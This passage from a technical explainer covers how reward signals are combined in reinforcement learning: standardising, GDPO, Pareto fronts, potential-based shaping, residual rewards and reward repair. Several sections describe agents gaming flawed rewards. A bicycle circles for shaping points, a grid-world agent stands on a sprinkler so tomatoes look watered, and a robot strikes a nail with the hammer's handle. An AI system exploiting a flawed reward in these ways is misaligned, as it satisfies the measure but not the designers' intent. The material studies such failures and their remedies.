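Over the four routes, the standard deviations are 6.2 for the rule, 1.4 for the preference score and 0.8 for the demonstration score. The standardised totals are −0.6 for A, 2.1 for B, −2.4 for C and 0.9 for D, so B ranks first. Much of this result is due to the −10 for standing still, which widens the rule's spread and so shrinks D's lead over B on the rule from 1.5 points to 0.24. B's lead over D in closeness to the expert grows from 1.2 to 1.5.

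Standardising is therefore another way of choosing weights. It sets each weight to one divided by the signal's standard deviation, which depends on what the agent has tried. Once the cart stops trying route C, the standard deviation of the rule over the remaining three routes is 0.85, so the rule counts about seven times as much as before, though nobody chose that change. Route B still scores highest. Standardising also magnifies the noise in a signal that hardly varies, because it divides by a small number.

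Clipping limits a signal to a fixed range. If the program clips the cart's preference score to lie between −1 and 1, routes B, C and D all score 1, and standing still loses its advantage. D then wins even with a preference weight of 40, at 43.0 against 42.7 for B and 27.5 for C. But A's score rises from −2 to −1, so the smallest weight at which D beats A goes up from one third to one half. If running the person over scored −8, clipping would raise that score to −1, the same as for brushing past. An upper limit on a learned score seems safer than a lower one, because very high scores are often extrapolations, and a lower limit can give a nuisance and a disaster the same score.

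### Task and style in character animation

Computer animators were early users of sums of this kind. They wanted simulated characters that complete a task, such as hitting a target, while moving like a person or an animal. A rule for the task is fairly easy to write, but a rule for natural movement is very hard. *DeepMimic* (2018) trained characters on

r = ω_I · r_imitation + ω_G · r_task,

where the imitation reward tracks a recorded motion, moment by moment. It is itself a weighted sum of four parts: 0.65 for the angles of the joints, 0.1 for their velocities, 0.15 for the positions of the hands and feet, and 0.1 for the centre of mass. Each part has the same exponential form as the cart's tracking reward. For hands and feet it is exp(−40 × the sum of squared errors in metres), so with everything else exact, one hand 10 centimetres out of place gives 0.67 and one hand 30 centimetres out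 gives 0.03. The joint angles have a factor of 2 in place of the 40, the velocities 0.1 and the centre of mass 10.

These inner factors convert radians and metres into numbers between 0 and 1, so the outer weights can be read as shares. They also act as a second set of weights, because reducing the 40 to 4 would leave the hands' share at 0.15, but errors of a few centimetres would then barely change the reward.

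*DeepMimic* reports that the reward alone was often not enough to teach difficult motions when every attempt began in the same pose and ran for a fixed time. A character that can't yet land a backflip gets a lower return for jumping than for staying on the ground, so it never discovers that a complete flip earns a higher one. Training therefore began each attempt at a random point in the recording, sometimes in mid-air, and ended it when the character fell. Because the demonstration supplied starting positions as well as a reward, the system's success can't be credited to the summed reward alone.

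Tracking gets awkward with many recordings, because at every moment the program has to decide which pose to compare with. *AMP* (2021) replaced it with a discriminator, in the manner of GAIL. The combined reward again has two terms, one for the task and one for style. The discriminator sees pairs of successive poses, without the actions or any information about the task, and learns to output 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the character's own. The style reward is

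r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²].

A discriminator output of 1 gives a style reward of 1, an output of 0 gives 0.75, and any output at or below −1 gives 0. The *AMP* reward therefore can't exceed 1 at any step. The common GAIL reward has no upper limit, so a few very convincing steps could outweigh the task reward. If the character's motion matches the recordings exactly, the best discriminator outputs 0 everywhere, and the *AMP* style reward is 0.75.

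The discriminator is trained without information about the task, so the same recordings can serve several tasks and the character can learn tasks that no recording shows, which is an advantage over imitation alone. The designer still chooses the two weights, and limiting each signal to 1 does not give them equal influence. A signal's influence depends on how much it varies among the behaviours that the agent is choosing between. If the style reward stays between 0.9 and 1 for everything the character is likely to try, it differs by at most 0.1 per step between any two of those behaviours.

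### Normalising within a group of answers

The same issue has become important in training language models, where a designer may want correct answers that are also short and in the right format. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to one question, then standardises their rewards within the group to get each answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. When there are several rewards, designers usually add them up for each answer and then standardise the totals.

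This throws information away, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, pointed out. Take groups of two answers and two pass/fail rewards. In one group the first answer earns 0 in total and the second earns 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. In another group the totals are 0 and 2. The mean and the standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. An answer that passes both checks gets no more credit than an answer that passes one. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives ±0.71 in both groups.)

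Their proposal, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), reverses the order. It standardises each reward within the group, multiplies by the weights and then adds:

A = w₁ z₁ + w₂ z₂ + …

With weights of 1, the group with totals 0 and 1 still gets advantages of −1 and +1, while the group with totals 0 and 2 gets −2 and +2. A last step standardises the advantages over the whole batch of questions, so their size does not grow with the number of rewards.

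GDPO doesn't recover every distinction. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO gives all three zero advantage. With equal weights GDPO does the same, because the two standardised lists are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues write that it would give nonzero advantages.

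Skipping the division by the standard deviation is a simpler change, but it did worse than both GRPO and GDPO when Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. On a public benchmark, averaged over five runs, GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format, GDPO reached 32.8% and 80.7%, and GRPO without the division reached 29.3% and 0%. With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 40.9% to 39.2% in accuracy and 82.2% to 81.6% in format.

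In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table lists accuracy on AIME, a hard competition, followed by the share of answers that were too long.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8%, 91.5% too long | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4%, 85.6% too long | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
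| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7%, 71.3% too long | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, equal in one and slightly worse in four. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. However, all the trained models were less accurate than the untrained ones. Training on the summed rewards made answers shorter but less accurate, and GDPO only reduced the loss of accuracy.

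Changing the weights had surprisingly little effect. The length reward is much easier to earn than the correctness reward, and in training the smallest model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length for the model with 7 billion parameters. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely changed, and not always in the expected direction. It clearly rose on AIME only at 0.25. Halving the weight on length therefore does not halve its influence on the model's behavior. A designer who needs a firm priority may do better to make one reward conditional on another, in this case by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct.

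Separate normalisation has the side effect of giving rare failures a heavy weight because they are rare. Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, half are correct and one has a format error. The standardised correctness score is +1 or −1. The standardised format score is +0.26 for the 15 well-formatted answers and −3.87 for the other. If the answer with the format error is correct, its advantage before the batch step is 1 − 3.87 = −2.87, which is lower than the −0.74 of a wrong answer in good format. This ranking is sensible if format errors break the software that reads the answers, but perhaps not otherwise.

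Other teams soon adopted GDPO. For example, *APE* (2026) uses it to train a program that rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information. Adoption is weak evidence that a method is better, and one engineer, Verma (2026), reports the opposite experience with a similar idea in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. He trained a search agent on five signals, including the quality of the answer, whether the retrieved text supports it, and the cost of searching. He tried four versions of his own method for standardising each signal separately, and none did as well as a single sum in which correctness controlled the other terms.

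Verma attributes the result to his signals not being independent. Searching well tends to produce better-supported answers but also uses more resources, so the separate advantages partly cancelled out and diluted the signal for a correct answer. This is plausible, since standardising gives a minor penalty the same spread as correctness. But one of his versions crashed and another ran out of memory, so the experiment is weak evidence about the idea and hardly any about GDPO itself. It does suggest that a designer should check how the signals are correlated before treating them as separate.

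### Choosing among trade-offs

None of these methods determines which weights are right. A designer can instead train several policies with different trade-offs and let people choose among them. Pareto dominance is a useful way to compare these policies. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) defines one policy as dominating another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Policies that no other policy dominates are Pareto-optimal, and their scores form the Pareto front.

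Pareto optimality doesn't rule out any of the cart's four routes, even standing still for 20 seconds. Route A scores best on the rule, B on the demonstration reward and C on the preference model, so no route dominates any of them. D beats A on preference and beats both B and C on the rule, so it isn't dominated either. In larger problems, the Pareto front excludes many policies that are bad by every measure, but it excludes fewer as signals are added, and someone still has to choose a point on it.

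There are also Pareto-optimal policies that no weighted sum with positive weights selects. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two signals. The third is Pareto-optimal, but with positive weights w₁ and w₂ it scores 4(w₁ + w₂), while the better of the other two scores at least 5(w₁ + w₂). Tossing a coin between the first two policies gives (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4) on both signals, but a cart that did this could hit people on half its trips and never move on the rest.

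*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) tested several existing methods on synthetic data with a known Pareto front and found that they consistently failed to reach it. Maximising one reward while keeping the other above a floor came close. The comparison isn't neutral, because the test was meant to motivate the paper's own method, which uses such a floor. However, the arithmetic above gives one reason why floors can succeed where weights fail.

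In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a hand-designed reward combined with human comparisons. They first train a policy on the hand-designed baseline, then ask people to compare pairs of trajectories. They use the answers and a learned reward estimator to produce Pareto-optimal policies that include behaviour people prefer. Starting from the baseline narrows the range of policies, so they ask people only where human judgement matters most. They also collected real preferences in a user study and used them to train a policy for social navigation, the cart's problem of reaching a destination with people in the way.

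When an objective is learned from comparisons, its errors carry over to the Pareto front. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, a bound on how far a policy that is optimal for the learned objectives can be from Pareto-optimal for the true ones. The bound gets looser as the learned objectives get less accurate. People choosing from a front computed with poor labels may therefore have only policies that are worse than they need to be.

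The other drawback is that every point on the front can require its own training run. *Which Preferences to Train On?* avoids this for language models by stating the desired trade-off in the prompt, so that a single model covers every point. In its experiments, this model's front was comparable to that of separately trained models.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

So far, the added signal has been meant to change what the agent ends up doing. Often a designer only wants to speed up learning, but an added reward can create a loop worth repeating forever, like the drinking in the grid world. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and gets 100 at the goal. The designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses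 1, so without discounting the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The remedy is from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

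F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole attempt that ends in state s_T, with the usual discounting, these bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt began. Every route from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best route stays the best. For the bicycle, a step forward now adds 3 and a step back subtracts 3, so going back and forth loses 2 points, as it did originally.

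The result also holds when actions have random outcomes. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. With the bonus it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The change is the same for every action in a given state, so the actions keep their order. Because this is true for every policy, near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, potential differences are the only bonuses of this kind guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

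How much a bonus speeds up learning depends on the potential. The ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state. With it, the best action in any state has an expected value of 0 and every worse action has a negative expected value, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. This function is unknown before training, but a rough estimate can take its place. On a grid where each move loses 1 point and goes as intended 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the best return as minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

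The guarantee extends to several signals at once, a setting that *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues) examines. If each objective has its own potential, shaping shifts every policy's score on that objective by the same amount from a given start, so it doesn't change which policies dominate which.

Because of the same cancellation, shaping cannot correct a wrong rule. Suppose the cart's designer turns the raters' dislike of near misses into a potential of −3 for every state within a metre of the person and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 1, the cart loses 3 points as it comes close and gets them back as it leaves. Route A still totals 5 and D 4.5, so the optimal policy still passes close to the person. With an ordinary penalty of 3, the cart would not get the points back, and D would be the best route.

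A bad potential can't make the optimal policy worse, but it can slow learning. Because real training stops before the optimum, a bad potential can also affect the policy the designer gets.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same contrast for rewards that track a reference. In the direct form, the agent receives the value of Φ at each step, and in the potential-based form it receives the improvement in Φ. *DeepMimic* and *AMP* use the direct form, which they need because the goal is for characters to move naturally even where an ugly movement would complete the task faster. A potential-based reward would have left the ugly movement optimal.

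The choice matters for robots now that large pretrained networks can estimate from video how far along a task a robot is. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 such methods, says these progress estimates can serve as potentials. Liang and colleagues also tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots and found that the step-by-step scores followed the course of an attempt more closely than the actual state of the task. If a robot holding the wrong object receives such a score directly at every step, it may earn a good return for appearing to make progress. When the score is used as a potential, it adds reward only for net change, so the task reward still determines which policy is optimal.

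That protection helps little if the task reward doesn't distinguish the right object from the wrong one. Liang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training a robot policy against a fixed learned reward increased both its successes and the number of times it handled the wrong object. To discourage that error, a designer has to add a reward term that changes which policy is best, and weight it correctly.

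## Learning a correction to an existing reward

A designer who adds a penalty to a rule usually has to guess how large it should be. People's comparisons can supply the size instead. The designer leaves the rule alone, and a neural network learns from the raters' choices what to add to it. This learned addition is the residual r′, and the total reward is

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a).

*Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) calls r⁰ the prior reward. It exists before training starts and stays fixed while the residual is learned. It can be a hand-written rule, a rule written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. The residual's network takes the value of r⁰ as an input, along with the state and the action.

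The sum takes the place of the preference score in the Bradley–Terry model. If R⁰ and R′ are the totals of the two parts over a clip, the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(R⁰₁ + R′₁) − (R⁰₂ + R′₂)])).

In the cart example, the rule gives route A 5 points and route D 4.5, so by itself it predicts that 38% of raters would prefer D. Suppose the raters prefer D because it stays clear of the person. A residual of +1 on D and −1 on A changes D's total to 5.5 and A's to 4, which raises the predicted share of raters who prefer D to 82%.

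In a weighted sum, the preference model is trained separately from the hand-designed reward, so it has to learn from the labels that reaching the goal is good. Adding the two then counts reaching the goal twice. A residual model is trained with the hand-designed reward already added to its output, so pairs which that reward ranks correctly by a wide margin add almost nothing to the loss. If the hand-designed reward is mostly right, the residual model should need fewer labels.

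### How far labels can move the rule

Many residuals fit the same labels. Adding 2 to D and nothing to A gives the same 82%, and so does subtracting 2 from A. Cao and colleagues use Bayes' rule to justify choosing a small residual:

p(r | labels) ∝ p(labels | r) · p(r)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the labels if r is the true reward, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The second is how plausible r was before anyone saw the labels. Cao and colleagues make this a normal distribution centred on the prior reward, so that p(r) is proportional to exp(−(r − r⁰)² / 2σ²). Here σ expresses how far off the designer thinks the rule may be. The most probable reward maximises the logarithm of the product, which apart from a constant is

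ln p(labels | r) − (r − r⁰)² / 2σ².

The first term is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, and r − r⁰ is the residual. Changing both signs turns the maximum into a minimum, so training should minimise

loss + r′² / 2σ².

A large residual therefore incurs a penalty, which a better fit to the labels must outweigh. With σ = 1, it takes between five and six unanimous labels for D over A to produce the residuals of +1 and −1 above. With σ = 0.1, which corresponds to much more trust in the rule, it takes about 550.

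Labels that go against people's intent also accumulate. In the cart example, 62% of raters prefer standing still to route B, while the rule puts B 13 points ahead. Taking this pair alone and σ = 1, B still leads by 2.3 points after ten labels, but after a little more than 50 the two are level. With unlimited labels the total simply reproduces the raters' choices, and the rule then matters only for behaviour that nobody compared. (In their appendix, Cao and colleagues average the loss over the labels without dividing the penalty in the same way. Taken literally, that version would keep the pull towards the rule equally strong however many labels arrived.)

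In the experiments, Cao and colleagues replace the squared penalty with tanh, which keeps the residual between −1 and 1 at each step but doesn't pull it toward zero within that range. Since a clip lasts 50 steps, the residual can change the clip's total reward by up to 50 in either direction. A prior that gives thousands of points per step would be practically impossible to correct, and one that gives thousandths of a point would soon have little effect. The designer still has to choose a scale, but only for the prior.

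Keeping r⁰ fixed also avoids a problem with training a single network on demonstrations and then on preferences. When Cao and colleagues did this on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the network almost stopped changing as soon as they switched losses. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 50 demonstrations, the resulting agent succeeded in only 20% of its attempts, while an agent that used the same demonstration reward as a fixed prior reached 100%.

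### Tests with rules, generated code and demonstrations

Cao and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks, with ten training runs each. In most, a robot arm manipulates something, for example opening a door or sweeping an object into a hole, and in others a simulated body learns to walk. A scripted teacher compared the clips, giving between 500 and 10,000 labels per run. The baseline in most comparisons was PEBBLE, an established method that learns its whole reward from preferences.

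The door-unlocking task gives the clearest evidence that both parts matter. Agents trained on a prior alone succeeded in at most 60% of attempts, while those trained with the residual reached 100%. In the earlier version of the paper, however, agents could learn some other tasks from a good hand-written rule without any residual. The difference was larger when the objects could be seen only through a camera. The rule then had access to the gripper's position and the object's starting position, but not the object's current position. Agents trained on such a rule almost never succeeded, while agents trained with the residual solved both camera tasks.

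The prior doesn't need to describe the whole task. The earlier version compared several rules on five manipulation tasks by their average success rate over all of training, which reflects both learning speed and final performance.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Preferences only (PEBBLE) | 64.4% |
| Residual on the object's distance from its target | 69.9% |
| Residual on the gripper's distance from the object | 76.3% |
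| Residual on both distances | 77.8% |
| Residual on an imitation reward | 71.2% |

The gripper has to reach the object before moving it, so a rule for reaching is useful from the start. An untrained arm that never touches the object learns little from a rule about where the object should end up. A good rule also reduced the number of labels needed. On the button task, with 1,000 labels instead of 10,000, PEBBLE ended at 59%, while the residual on both distances ended at 97%.

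In the latest version, rules written by a language model were the best of the three kinds of prior on the manipulation tasks. They did worse on walking, where the generated code rewarded the body for staying where it was. The residual first had to cancel that part of the prior, and learning was slower than with a simple hand-written rule to keep the torso upright.

The imitation prior was the weakest in most of the tasks where the agent had direct access to positions, even though the demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true reward. Cao and colleagues learned the prior with AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier, and froze its reward at a point where the agent trained with it succeeded in every test attempt. They attribute the prior's weakness to the distribution of the demonstrations. A new agent starts far from the expert's path, where the frozen reward is an extrapolation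 and the residual has to provide most of the guidance. With only 1,000 labels on the button task, the imitation prior did worse than no prior, at 46% against PEBBLE's 59%.

When Cao and colleagues gave every method the same image-processing network on the camera tasks, the rules did better in the end, although the imitation prior still led to faster learning. The imitation prior had seemed best at first, but it came with a network that AIRL had already trained.

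### Wrong labels and human labels

Cao and colleagues also flipped 10% of the scripted teacher's labels on the button task. This is harsher than ordinary human disagreement, which is mostly about close calls, because random flips also affect obvious pairs and create labels that no reward could fit. The baseline, a preference method called MRN, succeeded in 16.0% of attempts. Residual models succeeded in 98.8% and 91.3% with the two kinds of written rule, and in 46.5% with the imitation prior.

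These gains are much larger than in the earlier version, which built on PEBBLE and averaged success over training. There, the baseline scored 18% and the residual models between 17% and 35%, and Cao and colleagues concluded that wrong labels remained a serious problem. These two differences may account for much of the change. Still, one task is weak evidence that a residual makes preference learning robust to labeling mistakes.

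The one study with human labels used five volunteers. They saw each clip's cumulative reward above the animation, to help them choose between clips that looked equally good. Cao and colleagues note that most volunteers sometimes preferred the lower-scoring clip when the higher-scoring one looked clumsy, so they weren't relying only on the number. But because they could see the true reward, the study isn't a fair test of whether the method works with human judgement alone.

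Each run used a single prior, so the experiments combined preferences with either a rule or demonstrations, but not both. A designer could make r⁰ a sum of a rule and an imitation reward, but would have to choose their weights, and the residual would have to correct any mistake in that choice.

### When the prior points the wrong way

Cao and colleagues tried one deliberately bad prior, reversing the sign of a rule so that the arm earned more for moving away from the object. An agent trained on this rule alone learned nothing useful, but an agent trained on the rule plus the residual reached 100% success.

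For roughly the first 30,000 steps, most of the total reward came from the reversed rule. Within 50,000 steps, the total reward ranked nearly all pairs of clips as the teacher did, and the residual had grown larger than the prior. A reversed rule contains as much information as the original, and the residual network receives r⁰ as an input, so it only has to learn that lower values are better. With a prior unrelated to the task, there would be no such pattern to learn. On the door-unlocking task, the agent with the reversed rule still learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no prior to overcome.

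The residual's scale also limits what it can correct. A residual between −1 and 1 cannot reverse the order of two states whose prior rewards differ by 2 or more.

A rule that agents can exploit is a more realistic danger than a reversed one, because it looks sensible until an agent optimises it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested Cao and colleagues' method on exploitable rules. It used three of the simulations in which Pan and colleagues had studied flawed rewards (road traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing) and a small grid world where an agent should water tomatoes. In the grid world, the reward depends on how the tomatoes look, and standing on the sprinkler's square makes them all look watered.

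Here the residual corrected the reward poorly, even with many labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a problem with exploration. Raters compare attempts by the current agent, which is optimising a flawed reward. If the cars stop on the ramp in both clips, the rater can't indicate that merging would have been better. By contrast, a reward based on the distance to a door handle at least brings the arm to the handle, where clips begin to differ in useful ways.

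Their own method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), also learns an addition to a hand-designed reward, with two changes. First, raters compare the agent's attempts with those of a reference policy, which may be mediocre as long as it behaves differently. For the traffic and insulin tasks, the reference policy was a network trained to copy a few expert demonstrations, so the demonstrations supplied behavior for comparison rather than a reward.

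The second change concerns which score to correct. When a rule ranks a pair wrongly, training can raise the preferred attempt or lower the other one. Suppose the cart's reference policy takes the expert's route B, the rule gives A 5 points and B 3, and raters prefer B. A correction of 2.5 would reverse the order:

| Correction | A | B | D | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise B by 2.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | B |
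| Lower A by 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 | D |

Both corrections fit the label equally well. Raising B makes the cart copy the slow expert, while lowering A leaves it free to find D, which nobody has compared. PBRR favours the second kind, on the assumption that written rewards usually go wrong by paying too much for something bad. Its loss is

preference loss + λ₁ · L⁺ + λ₂ · L⁻.

L⁺ is the average squared correction on pairs that the original rule ranked correctly, so it discourages changes where none seem necessary. L⁻ is the average squared correction on the preferred attempt in pairs that the rule ranked wrongly, which pushes the change onto the other attempt. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over the rounds, so that enough labels can still raise a score if the assumption is false.

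By the end of training in all four environments, PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and Cao and colleagues' method. In every environment except traffic, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round. Both changes contributed. With the ordinary preference loss, the repaired reward was too high for the reference policy's mediocre actions, as in the first row of the table. With PBRR's loss but without the reference policy, Cao and colleagues' method matched PBRR only in traffic.

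Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free labels that compare how far each attempt falls short of the best possible one, which real raters are unlikely to provide. In the experiments, a program supplied all the labels, and each result is an average of three runs. The repaired rewards kept working under longer training for traffic and the epidemic, but for insulin the agent's results eventually got worse, so that reward probably still had an error the agent could exploit.

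### Letting preferences choose the rule

A residual leaves the original rule in place, even if that rule is poor. Preferences can also help choose a better rule. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) does this for robot manipulation and then adds a learned reward based on images.

They start from a system like the one described earlier, where a language model writes and revises reward functions, and keep the reward whose agent completes the task most often. Selecting rewards this way can fail. In one of their tasks, a robot has to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail with the hammer's head. The language model wrote rewards with one part for the hammering action and one for the position of the nail. Selecting for task completion favours a large weight on the nail's position, since that gets the nail in most directly, and the robot learned to hit the nail with the handle.

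Ni and colleagues instead score each candidate by the fraction of labelled pairs in which it gives the preferred clip the higher total. Suppose the labels for the cart rank D above A, B above A, and standing still above B. The original rule matches none of the three. With a penalty of 0.6 for brushing past the person, A drops to 4.4 points and the rule matches the first label. With a penalty of 3, A drops to 2 points and the rule also matches the second, so the penalty of 3 is the one to keep. Neither penalty makes the rule match the third label, which is good because that label goes against what people want.

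This check only adds up rewards over stored clips, so it needs no training, and the method can change the rule repeatedly while a single agent continues to learn. In CoRe, a language model writes four candidate rules in each of five rounds. The first rule still comes from a search based on task completion, because no labels exist yet. Over the following rounds, the success rate of agents trained on the rule alone rose from 36.0% to 93.3% at sweeping an object into a hole, and from 34.4% to 54.0% with the hammer.

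However, agreement measures only the order within each pair. A candidate can rank every stored clip correctly and still reward behaviour that no clip shows. The best candidate also can't contain a feature that the language model never proposed, which is why the second part is needed.

CoRe's second reward is a neural network that scores images. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, compares two short clips and estimates how far along the task is in each frame. The network trains on the comparisons, with an extra penalty if the distribution of its scores across frames is very different from that of the progress estimates. The penalty helps identify which moments in a clip led to the label. CoRe limits each reward to between −0.5 and 0.5 per step and adds the two.

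Ni and colleagues call the image reward a residual, but their loss applies to the image reward without the rule. This makes CoRe mathematically an equally weighted sum of the two rewards, in which the network can use labels to learn what the rule already covers. The two parts still depend on each other, because the rule helps determine which clips the agent produces for comparison.

The combination worked well in simulation. The table shows the final success rates on five tasks, averaged over three training runs.

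| Task | Rule alone | Image reward alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep into hole | 93.3% | 94.0% | 97.3% |
| Press button | 59.3% | 8.7% | 100.0% |
| Turn dial | 89.0% | 36.0% | 98.0% |
| Hammer | 54.0% | 49.3% | 98.0% |
| Insert peg | 88.0% | 36.0% | 100.0% |

Across all seven rigid-object tasks, CoRe averaged 99.0%, about the same as the benchmark's hand-designed reward at 99.3%. Eureka, a system that selects generated code by task completion, averaged 75.5%. The image reward did better than the rule on three tasks with cloth, rope and water, whose shapes are hard to describe in code. Combining the two again did best.

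Switching to newer models gave smaller gains than combining the rewards did. On the hammer task, writing the rules with GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-4.1 mini raised success from 54.0% to 54.7%. Labelling with Gemini 3 Flash instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the image reward's result from 49.3% to 62.6%.

Ni and colleagues also checked whether the rewards rise as an expert gets closer to finishing. On a scale where 1 means the reward always rises with progress and 0 means no relation, the image reward scored 0.56 without the frame estimates and 0.77 with them, and the combined reward scored 0.88. A high score is a good sign for learning speed but weaker evidence about reward hacking, because a reward is least likely to be exploited along an expert's path.

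All the preferences came from a vision-language model rather than from people, and its labels were rather unreliable. The model picked the clip that had actually got further with the task in 51.5% of pairs, picked the wrong clip in 15.0%, and gave no preference in the other 33.5%. If training leaves out the pairs without a preference, about 23% of the remaining labels are wrong, more than twice the share in Cao and colleagues' test. These errors may do less damage than randomly flipped labels if they fall mostly on pairs whose clips made similar progress.

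A bigger limitation is that the labels come from a vision-language model instructed to prefer the clip that ends closer to a picture of the finished task. The model receives three frames from each clip on the rigid-object tasks, and Ni and colleagues made the robot arm invisible to reduce errors. Such labels can hardly express how people want the arm to move. They might count against striking with the hammer's handle, since the hammer is visible, but the reported success rate doesn't show whether they do. According to Ni and colleagues, an agent trained only on the benchmark's reward for success also learned to strike with the handle. If handle strikes can earn that reward, they presumably count as successes too, and some of the successes in CoRe's 98.0% could be handle strikes.

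Ni and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real arm, in a setup they had first rebuilt in simulation. With the hammer, CoRe succeeded in 80% of 20 attempts, and the next-best method in 35%.

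## Fitting one reward to all the evidence

Weighted sums and residuals both add scores together. A designer can instead assume that there is one true reward, which nobody can observe, and treat the rule, the comparisons and the demonstrations as evidence about it. Bayes' rule, which Cao and colleagues applied to comparisons alone, then combines them:

p(r | evidence) ∝ p(r) · p(demonstrations | r) · p(comparisons | r) · p(rule | r)

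Here p(r) is the prior, or how plausible reward r is before considering the evidence, and the other factors are the likelihoods of the evidence if r is the true reward. The result, the posterior, gives a probability for every candidate reward. Since every source contributes a probability, nobody has to convert a distance from an expert into points. But each likelihood needs a formula that models how people behave.

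### Everything people do as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the same formula for every source. They describe whatever a person does as choosing an option c from a set C. A grounding function ψ turns each option into robot behaviour, so that the reward can score it. The probability of choosing c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

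where the sum runs over all the options c′ in C. The number β expresses how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

| Evidence | Options | Behaviour that the reward scores |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips on the screen | The chosen clip |
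| Demonstration | Every trajectory the expert could have shown | The trajectory the expert did show |
| Written rule | Every rule the designer could have written | What a robot following the rule does in the training environment |
| Off switch | Pressing it, or leaving the robot alone | The robot's motion so far, followed by standing still |

The model assumes that people make mistakes at random, and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who is content with choices that are, on average, within some distance of the best option. It does not account for a consistent bias, such as raters marking down every clip in which the cart comes near someone.

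Learning from a demonstration also requires assuming what else the expert could have done, whereas in a comparison the options are on the screen. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to a worse reward.

The joint probability of several choices is the product of their individual probabilities, each with its own β. This is correct only if the choices are independent given the true reward. If the same person gives the demonstration and the comparisons, one misunderstanding can affect all of them, and multiplying the probabilities then counts the same error several times as if it were independent evidence.

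### A written rule as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, supplies the likelihood for a written rule. It assumes that designers tend to write rules that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be the true weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote, and φ̃ the average feature totals of an agent that follows w̃ in the training environment. Then

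P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

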